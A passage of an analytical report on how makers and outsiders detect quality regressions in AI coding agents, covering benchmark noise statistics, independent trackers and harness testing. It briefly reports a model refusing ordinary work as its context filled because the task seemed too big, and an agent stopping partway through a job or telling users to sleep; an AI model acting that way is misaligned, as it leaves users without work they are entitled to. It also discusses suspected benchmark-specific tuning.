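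Shihipar adds that some qualities are hard to test. One of the team's most successful tools lets Claude stop and ask the user a question. Whether a question helps or annoys the user is partly a matter of preference. The team had fewer evaluations when it introduced the tool, and relied on dogfooding. Shihipar regards tool design as more of an art than a science, and Wu largely agrees. The team also relies on expert judgment in review, and a designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt.

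Cursor's engineers partly work in a similar way. Heule and Katz describe much of their work as "vision-driven", meaning that it begins with an opinion about what using the agent should be like. Before a new model launches, their colleagues try it and report problems while the engineers adjust the harness. The team noticed that one model began refusing work as its context window filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. They named this "context anxiety" and reduced it by changing the prompt. A benchmark of short tasks might never produce such behavior, which a person using the agent for a long session would notice quickly.

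Even some people who build evaluations accept that experienced users can judge an agent quickly. Podivilov and colleagues write that after four or five real sessions, a developer can usually tell which of two agents is nicer to work with. They built AgentLens to approximate that judgment automatically.

Skilled people are more likely to catch regressions if they use the product as customers do. Commenting on Anthropic's April postmortem, independent programmer Simon Willison said he had 11 sessions open of the kind affected by the idle-session bug, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Someone with those habits would have run into the bug constantly, but Anthropic's own dogfooding missed it. Moving more staff to the public build gives them the same software as customers, but they may still use it differently.

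### Measurement by outsiders

Another group thinks that makers should not be the only judges of their own products. MarginLab, a small project, runs the latest version of Claude Code every day on selected tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes its goal, which is to detect statistically significant declines. MarginLab started the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem and stresses that it has no ties to the companies that make the models. It tests the product as customers get it because, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a custom harness could hide a regression or create a false one.

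The argument from interest is that a company with overloaded servers could save money by giving each answer less computation, and that its customers would struggle to prove it. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Some users on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, were not reassured, though not all of them suspected dishonesty. One, a former senior executive at a large technology company, argued that well-meaning people can run a harmful system without any of them intending or noticing the harm. Others warned that a company could recognize a tracker's requests and treat them better than everyone else's. They recalled that makers of graphics cards had once tuned their software to do well on particular benchmarks.

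Some customers have published their own records. According to Rentier Digital, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on April 2, 2026, with data from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. A Hacker News user called noxa, who claims authorship of the analysis, accused Anthropic of cutting the model's reasoning when its servers were busy and of hiding the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Boris Cherny, who posts as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and he pointed to the lower default effort and a February change that let the model set the length of its own reasoning. The saved logs lacked the hidden reasoning, and Cherny suggested that this had probably influenced the analysis. The customers had detailed records of what the agent did but had to rely on Anthropic's account of what had changed inside the service.

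In *Introducing: Code Canary*, Benenson (2026) wants an "independent source of truth" made from developers' ratings. After a session, a developer spends about ten seconds rating the quality of the code and the number of corrections it needed. The service collects the rating and a few facts, such as the tool, the language and the type of task, but no code or prompts. A public dashboard shows the pooled results. Benenson prefers this to benchmarks because companies tune their models to do well on specific tests, and the models can behave very differently in real work.

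Outsiders have less money for testing than makers do. A co-author of SWE-bench advised MarginLab on Hacker News to use more tasks and run them several times a day. In another Hacker News thread, the tracker's developer agreed that results for a single day were too uncertain to be very useful. But even 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at normal API prices, so the project was using a $200 monthly subscription instead.

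### Changes in use, expectation or luck

The remaining view is that many reports of a decline have causes other than a worse product. The best support comes from the Codex investigation, in which Tibo's team attributed part of the problem to changes in how people used Codex. People were using compaction more and connecting more outside tools to the agent, and the team's evaluations indicated that simpler setups work better. Somebody who had added many tools over the summer could therefore get worse results in October from an unchanged product. A warning or advice might help them, but withdrawing the latest release wouldn't.

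Users' expectations also change. When one Hacker News user was sure that Claude was getting worse, another asked whether that user's expectations had simply risen. Developers who see an agent do well on easy jobs tend to give it harder ones, and it then fails more often.

Luck may matter more than people realize. Another commenter imagined an agent that gets 2% of prompts badly wrong and a user who has a few good weeks followed by a bad one. Suppose each user sends 50 prompts a week and the failures are independent. In any given week, about 36% of users will see no bad failures and about 8% will see three or more. Among 100,000 users, almost 2,900 would go from no bad failures one week to at least three the next. If even a small fraction of them posted about it, the posts would look like evidence of a regression.

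Makers have to consider this possibility whenever users complain. When a user told Cherny that Claude had started rushing to finish its work, Cherny asked for a report from the next such session to check whether the behavior was a fault or "within variance".

### Companies that hold several views

OpenAI's Codex investigation drew on all of these views except measurement by outsiders. In April, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual releases and more dogfooding. It also thanked the users who had sent feedback or published reproducible examples, and credited them with making the fixes possible.

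The Claude Code team has also changed its methods. Wu says it now tests each model's coding ability with outside benchmarks and a larger internal set, and is adding tests of behavior. For example, users dislike it when Claude tells them to go to sleep, or when it finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. The team ranks such complaints by priority and writes evaluations for them one by one. A user has to notice each problem once before a test can catch its return. Wu doesn't claim "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt is an improvement.

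A company can adopt all of these remedies, so the practical disagreement is about which results should be able to stop a release and where to spend limited engineering time.

| View | What went wrong | Proposed remedy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better offline evaluations | Tests were missing, too narrow or too noisy | Broader evaluations of every risky change, with scores for more than correctness | Broad, well-run evaluations keep missing regressions that makers later confirm |
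| Live measurement | Test tasks differed too much from real use | A/B tests, retention data, error alerts and feedback from users | Live metrics stay flat during a confirmed regression, or move only after complaints have exposed it |
| Skilled daily use | Staff ran different versions or worked differently from customers | Staff on the public build, trials inside the company, expert owners for critical parts | Staff with the customers' exact setup still miss what customers notice |
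| Outside measurement | Makers had blind spots and reasons to play down a decline | Independent trackers, pooled ratings and published logs | Outsiders miss confirmed faults, or report declines when nothing has changed |
| Changes in use, expectation or luck | People mistook other changes for a worse product | Comparisons of versions on the same work, and advice to users | Makers trace most waves of complaints to faults large enough to explain them |

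The views part on six questions:

1. Can a benchmark detect a drop of a few points? If that takes more runs than anyone can afford, both offline evaluations and independent trackers will miss mild regressions.
2. Do the tests run the product that users run? More tasks won't help if the fault occurs only on certain servers, in release builds or after an hour's break.
3. Does a passing patch mean good work for the user? Podivilov and Jain think it often doesn't, which would make the resolve rate a poor alarm even if it were perfectly precise.
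4. Can tests built for one product catch what public benchmarks miss? Microsoft, Cursor and Anthropic have all invested in such tests, but a team can write them only for problems it has thought of or already met.
5. Do measurements of live use catch what tests miss? They have to do so early enough to spare most users, and they have to separate a worse product from a change in who is using it.
6. How reliable are users' reports that a product has got worse? Ratings and published logs are of little use if luck and rising expectations explain most complaints, while a company that assumes they do may leave a real fault in place for weeks.

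## Can a benchmark detect a drop of a few points?

A benchmark score varies between runs even when the product hasn't changed. An agent that solves 29 of 50 tasks today may solve 26 tomorrow, because the model picks its words partly at random. To judge whether a new version is worse, a tester has to know how much the score varies without any change. Distinguishing a real drop of a few points from this variation takes far more attempts than a typical benchmark run contains.

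### The error in a pass rate

Statisticians describe this movement with the standard error, roughly the typical gap between a measured pass rate and the true one. If p is the true pass rate and n is the number of independent attempts, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 58% and n = 50, the standard error is 7 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a score from 50 tasks has a margin of error of about ±14 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

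A comparison of two versions has error on both sides. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the standard methods for planning experiments to language models. In the simplest case, each version attempts its own random draw of tasks, and the number of attempts that each needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates of the two versions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%, so the test will detect a real drop of the chosen size four times out of five. For a fall from 58% to 55%, the formula gives about 4,300 attempts per version.

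At $2 to $3 an attempt, the rate implied by the MarginLab developer's estimate on Hacker News, small drops quickly become expensive to find.

| Fall from 58% | Attempts per version | Approximate cost per version | Time at 50 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | $800 to $1,200 | 8 days |
| 5 points | 1,550 | $3,100 to $4,600 | 1 month |
| 3 points | 4,300 | $8,600 to $12,900 | 3 months |
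| 1 point | 38,400 | $77,000 to $115,000 | 2 years |

The number of attempts needed also depends on the starting pass rate. The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 100%, so detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes only about 420 attempts. This is one reason to keep a suite of tasks that the agent nearly always solves.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

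The table assumes that each version gets different tasks, which is wasteful. Some tasks are hard for every version, and if both versions attempt the same ones, the difficulty cancels out when the tester compares results task by task. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in noise and gives a formula for the number of tasks needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts that versions A and B make at each task. The σ² terms measure how much a version's result on one task varies randomly between attempts. ω² measures how unevenly the change affects different tasks, and is zero if the change lowers the chance of success by the same amount on every task. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of this random variation but doesn't reduce ω², which only more tasks can compensate for.

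In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and their scores are moderately correlated across questions. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Scores from two versions of one agent should be much more closely correlated. In the extreme case where ω² is zero, the same test with ten answers per question could detect a difference of about 3.6 points.

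Miller also suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from an example in which scores don't vary by chance from run to run, as in a multiple-choice test where the tester can read the model's probability for each answer directly. Testers can't remove chance this way with a coding agent, because it has to work through the whole task before anyone can score it.

### How much identical runs differ

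*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much benchmark scores vary by chance. The study tested three open models, each in two harnesses and at two settings for randomness. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between those runs.

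The standard deviation of a full run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two single runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. A team that runs the benchmark once before and once after an update therefore can't tell a 3-point regression from random variation between runs.

Small differences grow because an agent builds on its own earlier words. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one case, the task was to make a class in the web framework Django easier to loop over. Two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code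 and solved the task.

That example came from runs with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The model should then always choose its most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the outcome. With the temperature at zero, the standard deviation for one combination rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, and another agent's pass rate dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so is also a problem for a regression test because customers don't use the product that way.

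More runs make smaller differences detectable. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine full runs per version, and a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same method, detecting a 3-point difference takes four runs, or 2,000 attempts. That is less than half of the 4,300 in the table above, because the runs reuse the same tasks.

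At $2 to $3 an attempt, testing one version to that standard would cost $4,000 to $6,000. Codex has about 12 releases a week, so testing them all would cost roughly $50,000 to $75,000 a week. An independent tracker could not afford this, but a large AI company could if it cared enough about 3-point drops, and it pays less than the public price for its own model.

These figures may be too optimistic for real products. Neither harness in the experiment used compaction, which long Claude Code and Codex sessions depend on, and the researchers left its effect on the noise to future work. They also expect results on longer tasks to vary more, since an early difference has more time to grow. On the other hand, the score of an agent that solves nearly all the tasks would vary less by chance than those of the open models in the experiment, which solved between about a sixth and two thirds of them.

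### Faults that reach few requests

The calculations so far are for changes that affect every attempt, but many of the documented faults affected only a small share of attempts. For example, Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4.

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of attempts and lowers their chance of success by 30 points. The 30 points is an assumption, since Anthropic published no such figure. The average pass rate then falls by 0.24 points, which takes roughly 660,000 attempts per version to detect, or 36 years at 50 a day. Even in the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, the pass rate would have fallen by only 4.8 points under the same assumption. A tester would have needed about 1,700 attempts to detect that, all made before the error rate changed again.

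But one attempt at a task involves many requests. With 50 independent requests, about a third of attempts would get at least one bad reply. If each of those attempts lost the full 30 points, the average would fall by about 10 points, and a tester could detect the drop with about 400 attempts. That surely overstates the damage, because one bad reply in 50 does less harm than 50 bad replies. If each affected attempt loses only 3 points, the average falls by 1 point and the tester needs about 38,000 attempts.

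Anthropic's "sticky" routing concentrated the damage in fewer sessions, which moves the average back toward the 660,000 case. It also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. A tester whose attempts all go through a faulty server will see a big drop, while one whose attempts all miss it will see none. Either could be wrong about the service as a whole, even with a respectable sample size.

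If engineers inside the company can send test requests to each kind of server separately, a 30-point drop on one kind becomes obvious after about 40 attempts on each. OpenAI did something like this in October 2025 when it evaluated Codex on every type of hardware. This takes a tiny fraction of the attempts needed to detect the problem in the overall average, but it works only when the engineers have already thought of hardware as a possible cause.

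### False alarms

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. A tracker that runs one such test a day will have about 18 false alarms a year, roughly half of them apparent improvements. The chance of at least one false alarm in any 30 days is 79%.

A stricter threshold could cut false alarms to one a year, but a daily test of 50 tasks would then have to ignore any change smaller than about 21 points, and it would miss almost every real drop. Even with the ordinary 14-point threshold, a true drop of 3 points would set off the alarm on only about one day in 16, and a true drop of 10 points on about three days in ten.

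The same thing happens when a company tests each change on many benchmarks. If a team runs 20 evaluations on every edit to its system prompt, it should expect an average of one per edit to show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, even if the edits have no effect. The team can repeat the suspicious evaluation before acting, which takes much less compute than repeating all 20.

### Differences in the test computers

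Extra attempts reduce the effect of luck on a benchmark score, but they don't correct for a difference in test conditions, which affects every attempt in the same direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how large this effect can be.

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's test cluster enforced the recommendation as a hard limit and stopped any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of such infrastructure errors, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

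Raising the containers' memory limit to three times the recommended amount mainly reduced crashes. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than the noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent started solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and with a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

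The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave the agent up to five times the usual memory on 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Chance alone could produce a gap that large with that many attempts, although the score rose steadily as the memory increased.

A team that compares two versions can avoid most of this by testing both on identical machines, but an update can also change the resources the agent needs. If a new version runs heavier test suites before it finishes, it may look worse than the old one on a small machine and better on a large one. Both results would be correct, and which one matters depends on the computers customers use.

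Time of day is harder to control. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates vary with it, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured the effect. A company can reserve hardware for its evaluations, but outsiders have to use the public service. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

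Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that left the results unchanged, and they gave the agent eight hours for every task. Agents now hit fewer time limits and errors than in version 3.0. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, with all of the latest models solving them five times out of five.

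This makes the benchmark more precise, but it interrupts any record of scores over time. Under the new numbering system, a change in the first number means testers must run their agents again, a change in the second means they need only regrade the old results, and a change in the third leaves the scores valid. Anyone tracking a product across the move from 3.0 to 4.0 therefore has to test an old version of the product on the new tasks, or they may mistake a change in the benchmark for a change in the agent.

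### MarginLab's alert in January 2026

MarginLab's tracker is the best public example of these problems, because it was running when Anthropic introduced a known fault. It runs 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks each day, treats each attempt as an independent pass-or-fail trial, and tests for significant changes over a day, a week and a month. It follows the newest release and the best available model, so an alarm doesn't show which layer of the product has changed.

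In late January 2026 the tracker reported a statistically significant decline. The pass rate over the past month was 54% across 655 attempts, compared with a baseline of 58%. On Hacker News, a member of the Claude Code team responded by confirming the harness fault of January 26 to 28. Many readers took this as confirmation that the tracker had worked.

The SWE-bench co-author who thought the test was too small also objected that some of the movement in scores could come from things like overloaded servers, and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would cut the daily margin of error from 14 points to about 2, but cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at API prices.

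Several people replied that a tracker should measure the effects of server load, since worse code affects customers whether it comes from heavy traffic or a new release. One commenter sensibly added that the tracker should count a worse answer from a busy server but not a refused request, because a real user would wait and try again.

Load is part of the product, but a single daily test samples it badly, because a shift from a quiet hour to a busy one could look like a regression. Spreading the same 50 attempts over 24 hours would help at no extra cost. Nobody in the discussion had data on whether heavy load lowers Claude's average performance or only makes it more variable.

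Other commenters questioned the baseline. Whether the drop was statistically significant depends on how precisely MarginLab knew the 58%. If that figure was exactly right, the drop of 4 points is about 2.1 standard errors, just over the usual threshold of 1.96. If MarginLab estimated it from another 655 attempts, it had its own sampling error, and the drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

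MarginLab appears to have treated the baseline as exact. According to one commenter, it drew the margin of error around the baseline and checked whether the new score fell outside it, when it should have used the margin of error for the difference between the two scores. That criticism is correct, and the baseline can't have been exact, because the published record began only on January 8.

However, if MarginLab's tracker reuses the same 50 tasks every day, the coin-toss formula overstates the noise, for the reason Miller gives. With the median noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found, the drop would be about 2.2 standard errors, even allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. That noise estimate comes from other agents on another benchmark and ignores daily changes in server load, so it can't justify the alert by itself. Results for each task would allow a proper calculation.

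The dates don't fit the fault very well either. A 4-point shortfall over 655 attempts is about 26 tasks, but the fault was live for at most three of the daily tests, or 150 attempts. To cause the whole shortfall, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points, which would very probably have set off the daily alarm too. The one daily score that commenters mentioned was 50%, only four tasks below the baseline. The fault may have contributed to the decline, but it probably doesn't account for all of it, and chance is the simplest explanation for the rest.

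The alert also didn't give Anthropic any useful warning, since the company had already rolled back the change by the time the discussion began.

### The tracker in March and April 2026

Anthropic later confirmed three faults, two of which were live on April 6, 2026. That day, StanAngeloff opened the discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* about a customer's detailed complaint, and noted that MarginLab's tracker was "reporting Nominal", meaning it had detected no significant change.

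*The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an essay published the next day, treats this as typical. It argues that a benchmark can look normal while users' experience gets worse because, as Anthropic noted, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but the tracker's "Nominal" reading is weak support for it unless the tracker could have detected the faults.

MarginLab's tracker couldn't have detected the idle-session bug, because benchmark tasks never trigger it. But the lower default for reasoning effort had been in effect since March 4, so the tracker could have collected a full month of affected attempts. By then MarginLab had published its thresholds, which *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists as a change of 13.8 points for one day's 50 attempts, 4.8 points for a week's 350 and 2.3 points for a month's 1,400.

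With a threshold of 2.3 points, the tracker would detect a true fall of 2.3 points only half the time, a fall of 2 points about 40% of the time, and a fall of 5 points almost always. So if the tracker used the default effort, and if its baseline dated from before March 4, "Nominal" suggests that lower effort reduced Claude Code's score on these tasks by less than 5 points. This is consistent with Anthropic's own evaluations, which had shown a slight loss.

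The suspicion that Anthropic treats trackers better than customers came up again. One commenter reasoned that the company has no motive to save computation on requests that customers pay for individually. But MarginLab was using a subscription, at least in January, and Anthropic would have a motive to save computation on those. Special treatment isn't needed to explain why the tracker reported no drop.

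The tracker might also have detected the lower effort from token use, which its newer version records along with cost, running time and tool calls. Less reasoning should mean fewer tokens, and a big change in token use is easier to detect than a small change in the pass rate. If the number of tokens per attempt has a standard deviation as large as its average, detecting a 20% fall would take about 390 attempts, or eight days of testing. Such a fall wouldn't prove that the product had become worse, since an agent can also save tokens by working more efficiently, but the tester would know when something changed.

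The third fault, the word limit, took effect on April 16, together with the release of a new model, Opus 4.7. Trackers therefore had no earlier score for the model to compare against. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* sets each model's baseline as its median score in its first 14 days. For Opus 4.7 that was about 65%, up from about 54% for Opus 4.6. The word limit was in force for the first four of those days, so the baseline included the regression. The improvement from the new model was also much larger than the 3% loss Anthropic found on one evaluation, and would have hidden it.

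Brown later reported that Claude Code had dropped to 52%, and called the change real because it passed the significance threshold. That claim deserves some skepticism, since Brown doesn't say how many tasks a daily score is based on. If it is 50, the drop is about 1.9 standard errors. Even if performance hadn't changed, 95 daily tests should produce about five false alarms. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch between models, and so benefits if they think models decline without warning. A week of low scores would be better evidence, as Brown acknowledges, but the post gives a figure for only one day.

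### What would settle the question

An outsider could find out whether the January fault lowered Claude Code's pass rate by testing the faulty version again, if it can still be installed. Customers have gone back to older versions before. The tester would alternate between the faulty and repaired versions on the same tasks, so that server load affected both equally. If the noise is similar to what Bjarnason and colleagues found, about 2,000 attempts per version would be enough to detect a 3-point drop. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the public set has 731 tasks, so three attempts at each would be slightly more than enough.

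A permanent tracker could use the same design by keeping an old version of Claude Code as a reference. If only the newest version's score falls, the fault is probably in the harness, but if both scores fall together, it is more likely in the model or the servers. The separation is imperfect because a company can change some settings from its own servers, but this is much better than comparing today's score with last month's.

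Commenters in the January discussion proposed two further controls. One was to also run an open model on a fixed server, which would reveal any drift in the test itself. The other was to test Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Claude model, to show what the chart would look like if Anthropic secretly substituted it. The person who suggested this doubted that Anthropic had done so, because the scores moved up and down by small amounts, and a change of model should produce a sudden, lasting shift.

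Anthropic could answer the question about March more easily than anyone else. It could run Opus 4.6 on the tracker's tasks at medium and high effort, a few thousand times each, and publish the difference with its margin of error. It ran more than 2,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks for each setting in its memory experiment, so it can run a test of this size. A difference of 2 or 3 points would mean that the tracker was too small to detect a real loss. A difference near zero would mean that these tasks don't measure what customers were complaining about, and that more attempts would not have helped.

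## Do the tests run the product that users run?

More attempts help only if the benchmark runs the part of the product that changed. Many published scores come from tests that replace the product's harness with another one. Tests that use the real harness usually run a single task in a new session, but most of the faults in Claude Code and Codex caused problems under other conditions.

### A model in another harness

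*SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub tasks, compares models in the usual way. Its maintainers run every model in the same minimal harness, with the same prompts and a 128,000-token context window if the model supports it, and they repeat the whole benchmark five times.

That is a sensible way to rank models, but it leaves Claude Code and Codex untested. If Anthropic adds a harmful line to Claude Code's system prompt, a benchmark that calls the model with its own prompt will give the same score as before. All three faults of March and April 2026 were in the product around the model. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, was unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Daily tests of Opus 4.6 through the API, even with thousands of attempts,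 would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were complaining.

One advantage of testing with a fixed harness is that the harness can't cause a drop in score, so the tester knows to look at the model or the servers. Such a test could in principle have picked up the serving faults of August 2025.

Running the shipped harness is no longer technically difficult. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) ran Claude Code 2.1.108 and Qwen Code 0.14.4, each with three models, on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, a total of 14,922 runs. They used Harbor, a tool that prepares each task, launches the agent and checks the result. They recorded the exact versions, so somebody else could repeat the test on a later release.

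### What a fresh task leaves out

Records of real use show how much a benchmark task omits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code. The full set contains more than 229,000 user prompts, an average of about 13 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that a typical session has about four turns, each leading to around ten agent actions. A few very long sessions could explain why the *SWE-chat* average is higher, and the two groups of users also differ.

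A SWE-bench task has one turn, so no user interrupts the agent or objects to its work. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code users interrupted or objected on about half of their prompts. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent started a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of the work. In 28%, it used a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. Agents also made more than 27,000 calls to tools that users had connected themselves and that a clean test installation doesn't have.

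Developers who publish their logs aren't typical of all users. About 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool, and a session usually doesn't reach the dataset if the user discards all its work. Baumann and colleagues also don't report how often a session sits idle for more than an hour. That could probably be calculated from the logs, since they already leave out pauses of more than two minutes when they measure a session's length.

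The table lists the conditions a test would have needed to reproduce to encounter each documented fault. The last column covers the hypothetical case in which a tester ran one fresh benchmark task in the public version of the product.

| Fault | What a test had to reproduce | Would a fresh task have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | The live routing system, at a moment when it sent a short request to the wrong servers | Rarely, except around August 31 |
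| Claude: corrupted output | TPU servers with the faulty configuration | By chance |
| Claude: top-k compiler bug | TPU servers with certain model configurations and batch sizes | By chance |
| Codex: older hardware | The older machines | By chance |
| Codex: repeated compaction | A session long enough for several compactions | Hardly ever |
| Codex: sampling bug | The live code that restricts output to a format | In under 0.25% of sessions |
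| Codex: deleted environment variables | A release build, on a computer whose tools find their libraries through those variables | Only if the task needed such tools |
| Claude Code: January fault | The public build of those days; Anthropic hasn't said what triggered the fault | Unknown |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | The public build with the effort setting left alone | Yes |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | A session idle for over an hour, then several more turns, without the staff-only experiment | No |
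| Claude Code: word limit | The complete new system prompt | Yes |
| Codex: excessive usage | An ordinary subscription, with a record of the remaining allowance | Probably, but only the allowance would show it |

Only two of the twelve faults, the lower reasoning effort and the word limit, were certain to occur in a fresh task. Anthropic's evaluations detected both, the lower effort before release and the word limit when engineers ran a broader set of tests. OpenAI's evaluations likewise showed the effects of old hardware and repeated compaction once engineers ran them under those conditions. This is fairly good evidence that offline evaluations can detect such faults when run under the conditions that produce them, and that limited coverage was a bigger problem than insensitivity.

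However, a team cannot test every combination of conditions. Six conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a resumed session or a connected tool, make 64 combinations. Detecting a 10-point drop takes roughly 390 attempts per version, so testing every combination separately would take about 25,000 attempts for each release. The team has to decide which conditions matter, and it can easily leave out the one that triggers the next fault.

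### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

The most thorough published test of a shipped harness over time is the Qwen Code experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues. They installed releases from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3 and connected each one to the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, on their own server, so silent model updates and overloaded public servers could not have caused any change.

Of the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 20 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, 25 would take 15 minutes to an hour, and five would take one to four hours. The agent had ten minutes for each attempt, and the whole experiment took 3,500 runs.

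The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%. An early release, 0.0.14, had one of the best scores. The correlation between a release's place in the sequence and its resolve rate was 0.21, where 0 means no trend and 1 means every release beat the one before. Chance alone would often produce a correlation that large (p = 0.23).

Token use rose much more consistently, with a correlation of 0.74. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%, which the paper's summary somewhat overstates as nearly double. The agent used about 2.7 times as many tokens on tasks it failed as on tasks it solved, perhaps because it kept editing and retesting without making progress.

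The researchers attribute the increase to two changes. The instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at the start grew by about 8%, and later releases took 18% more turns. Each call to the model repeats the conversation so far, so the input grows with every turn. But these changes would raise the total by less than 40% if each turn added the same amount of text as before. Longer tool outputs may account for some of the rest.

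Release 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and had the same resolve rate, 26%, but it used 52% more tokens per task, up from 216,600 to 329,900. Developers had rewritten the tools that search a project's files and changed how the harness presents tool outputs to the model. A test that used its own search tools instead of the product's couldn't have detected the increase.

The researchers divided the harness's code into ten components and compared changes in each with changes in quality to find the riskiest parts. Releases that added a lot of code to the model interface, which formats requests to the model and interprets its replies, tended to resolve fewer tasks than the release before. Growth in the context management code was associated with higher token use. Security fixes and repairs to the code that supports extensions were associated with lower token use, so the researchers consider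 those components safer to change.

Releases with a larger share of new features tended to resolve more tasks, but also to use more tokens and tool calls. Those with a larger share of bug fixes tended to use more tokens without resolving more tasks. There were exceptions, however. For example, token use fell by 26% in release 0.1.2, which repaired the code for compressing long conversations. This suggests that a fresh task can occasionally get long enough to need compression.

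### How much the Qwen Code experiment proves

The two runs of each task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, so about six of the 50 tasks changed between pass and fail when nothing else had changed. This randomness gives each release's score a standard error of about 2.5 points. Two releases would have to differ by about 10 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the change affected every task equally. The researchers nevertheless take the 87.7% agreement as confirmation that the differences between releases are real.

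The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether any one release was slightly worse than its predecessor, but more about the series as a whole. Luck alone would typically spread 35 such scores over about 10 points, and the actual spread was 16, so some releases probably did differ. But the trend test was likely to detect a steady improvement only if it totaled at least roughly 6 points over the series, so "no significant improvement" doesn't rule out a gain that users would appreciate. The evidence that token use rose is much stronger.

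A release that takes more turns is also more likely to hit the ten-minute limit. The agent produced no patch on 6% to 48% of tasks, depending on the release, and the paper doesn't report how many of those attempts ran out of time. Users don't normally stop an agent after ten minutes, so some later releases might do better in real use than they did in these tests.

The evidence about components is weaker. Ten components, nine measures of how the code changed and three measures of quality allow up to 270 correlations. The researchers ran the analysis twice, once on each release's overall quality and once on the change in quality since the previous release. At the 5% level, chance would produce about 13 significant results each time, but the paper lists five in the first analysis and six in the second. The researchers say they corrected for the number of tests, but the listed p-values are uncorrected.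 The strongest result (p = 0.003) wouldn't be significant after correcting for 270 tests.

Oddly, restructuring the user interface had a stronger negative correlation with the resolve rate (−0.39) than adding to the model interface did (−0.34), yet the paper interprets the first as a benefit and the second as harm.

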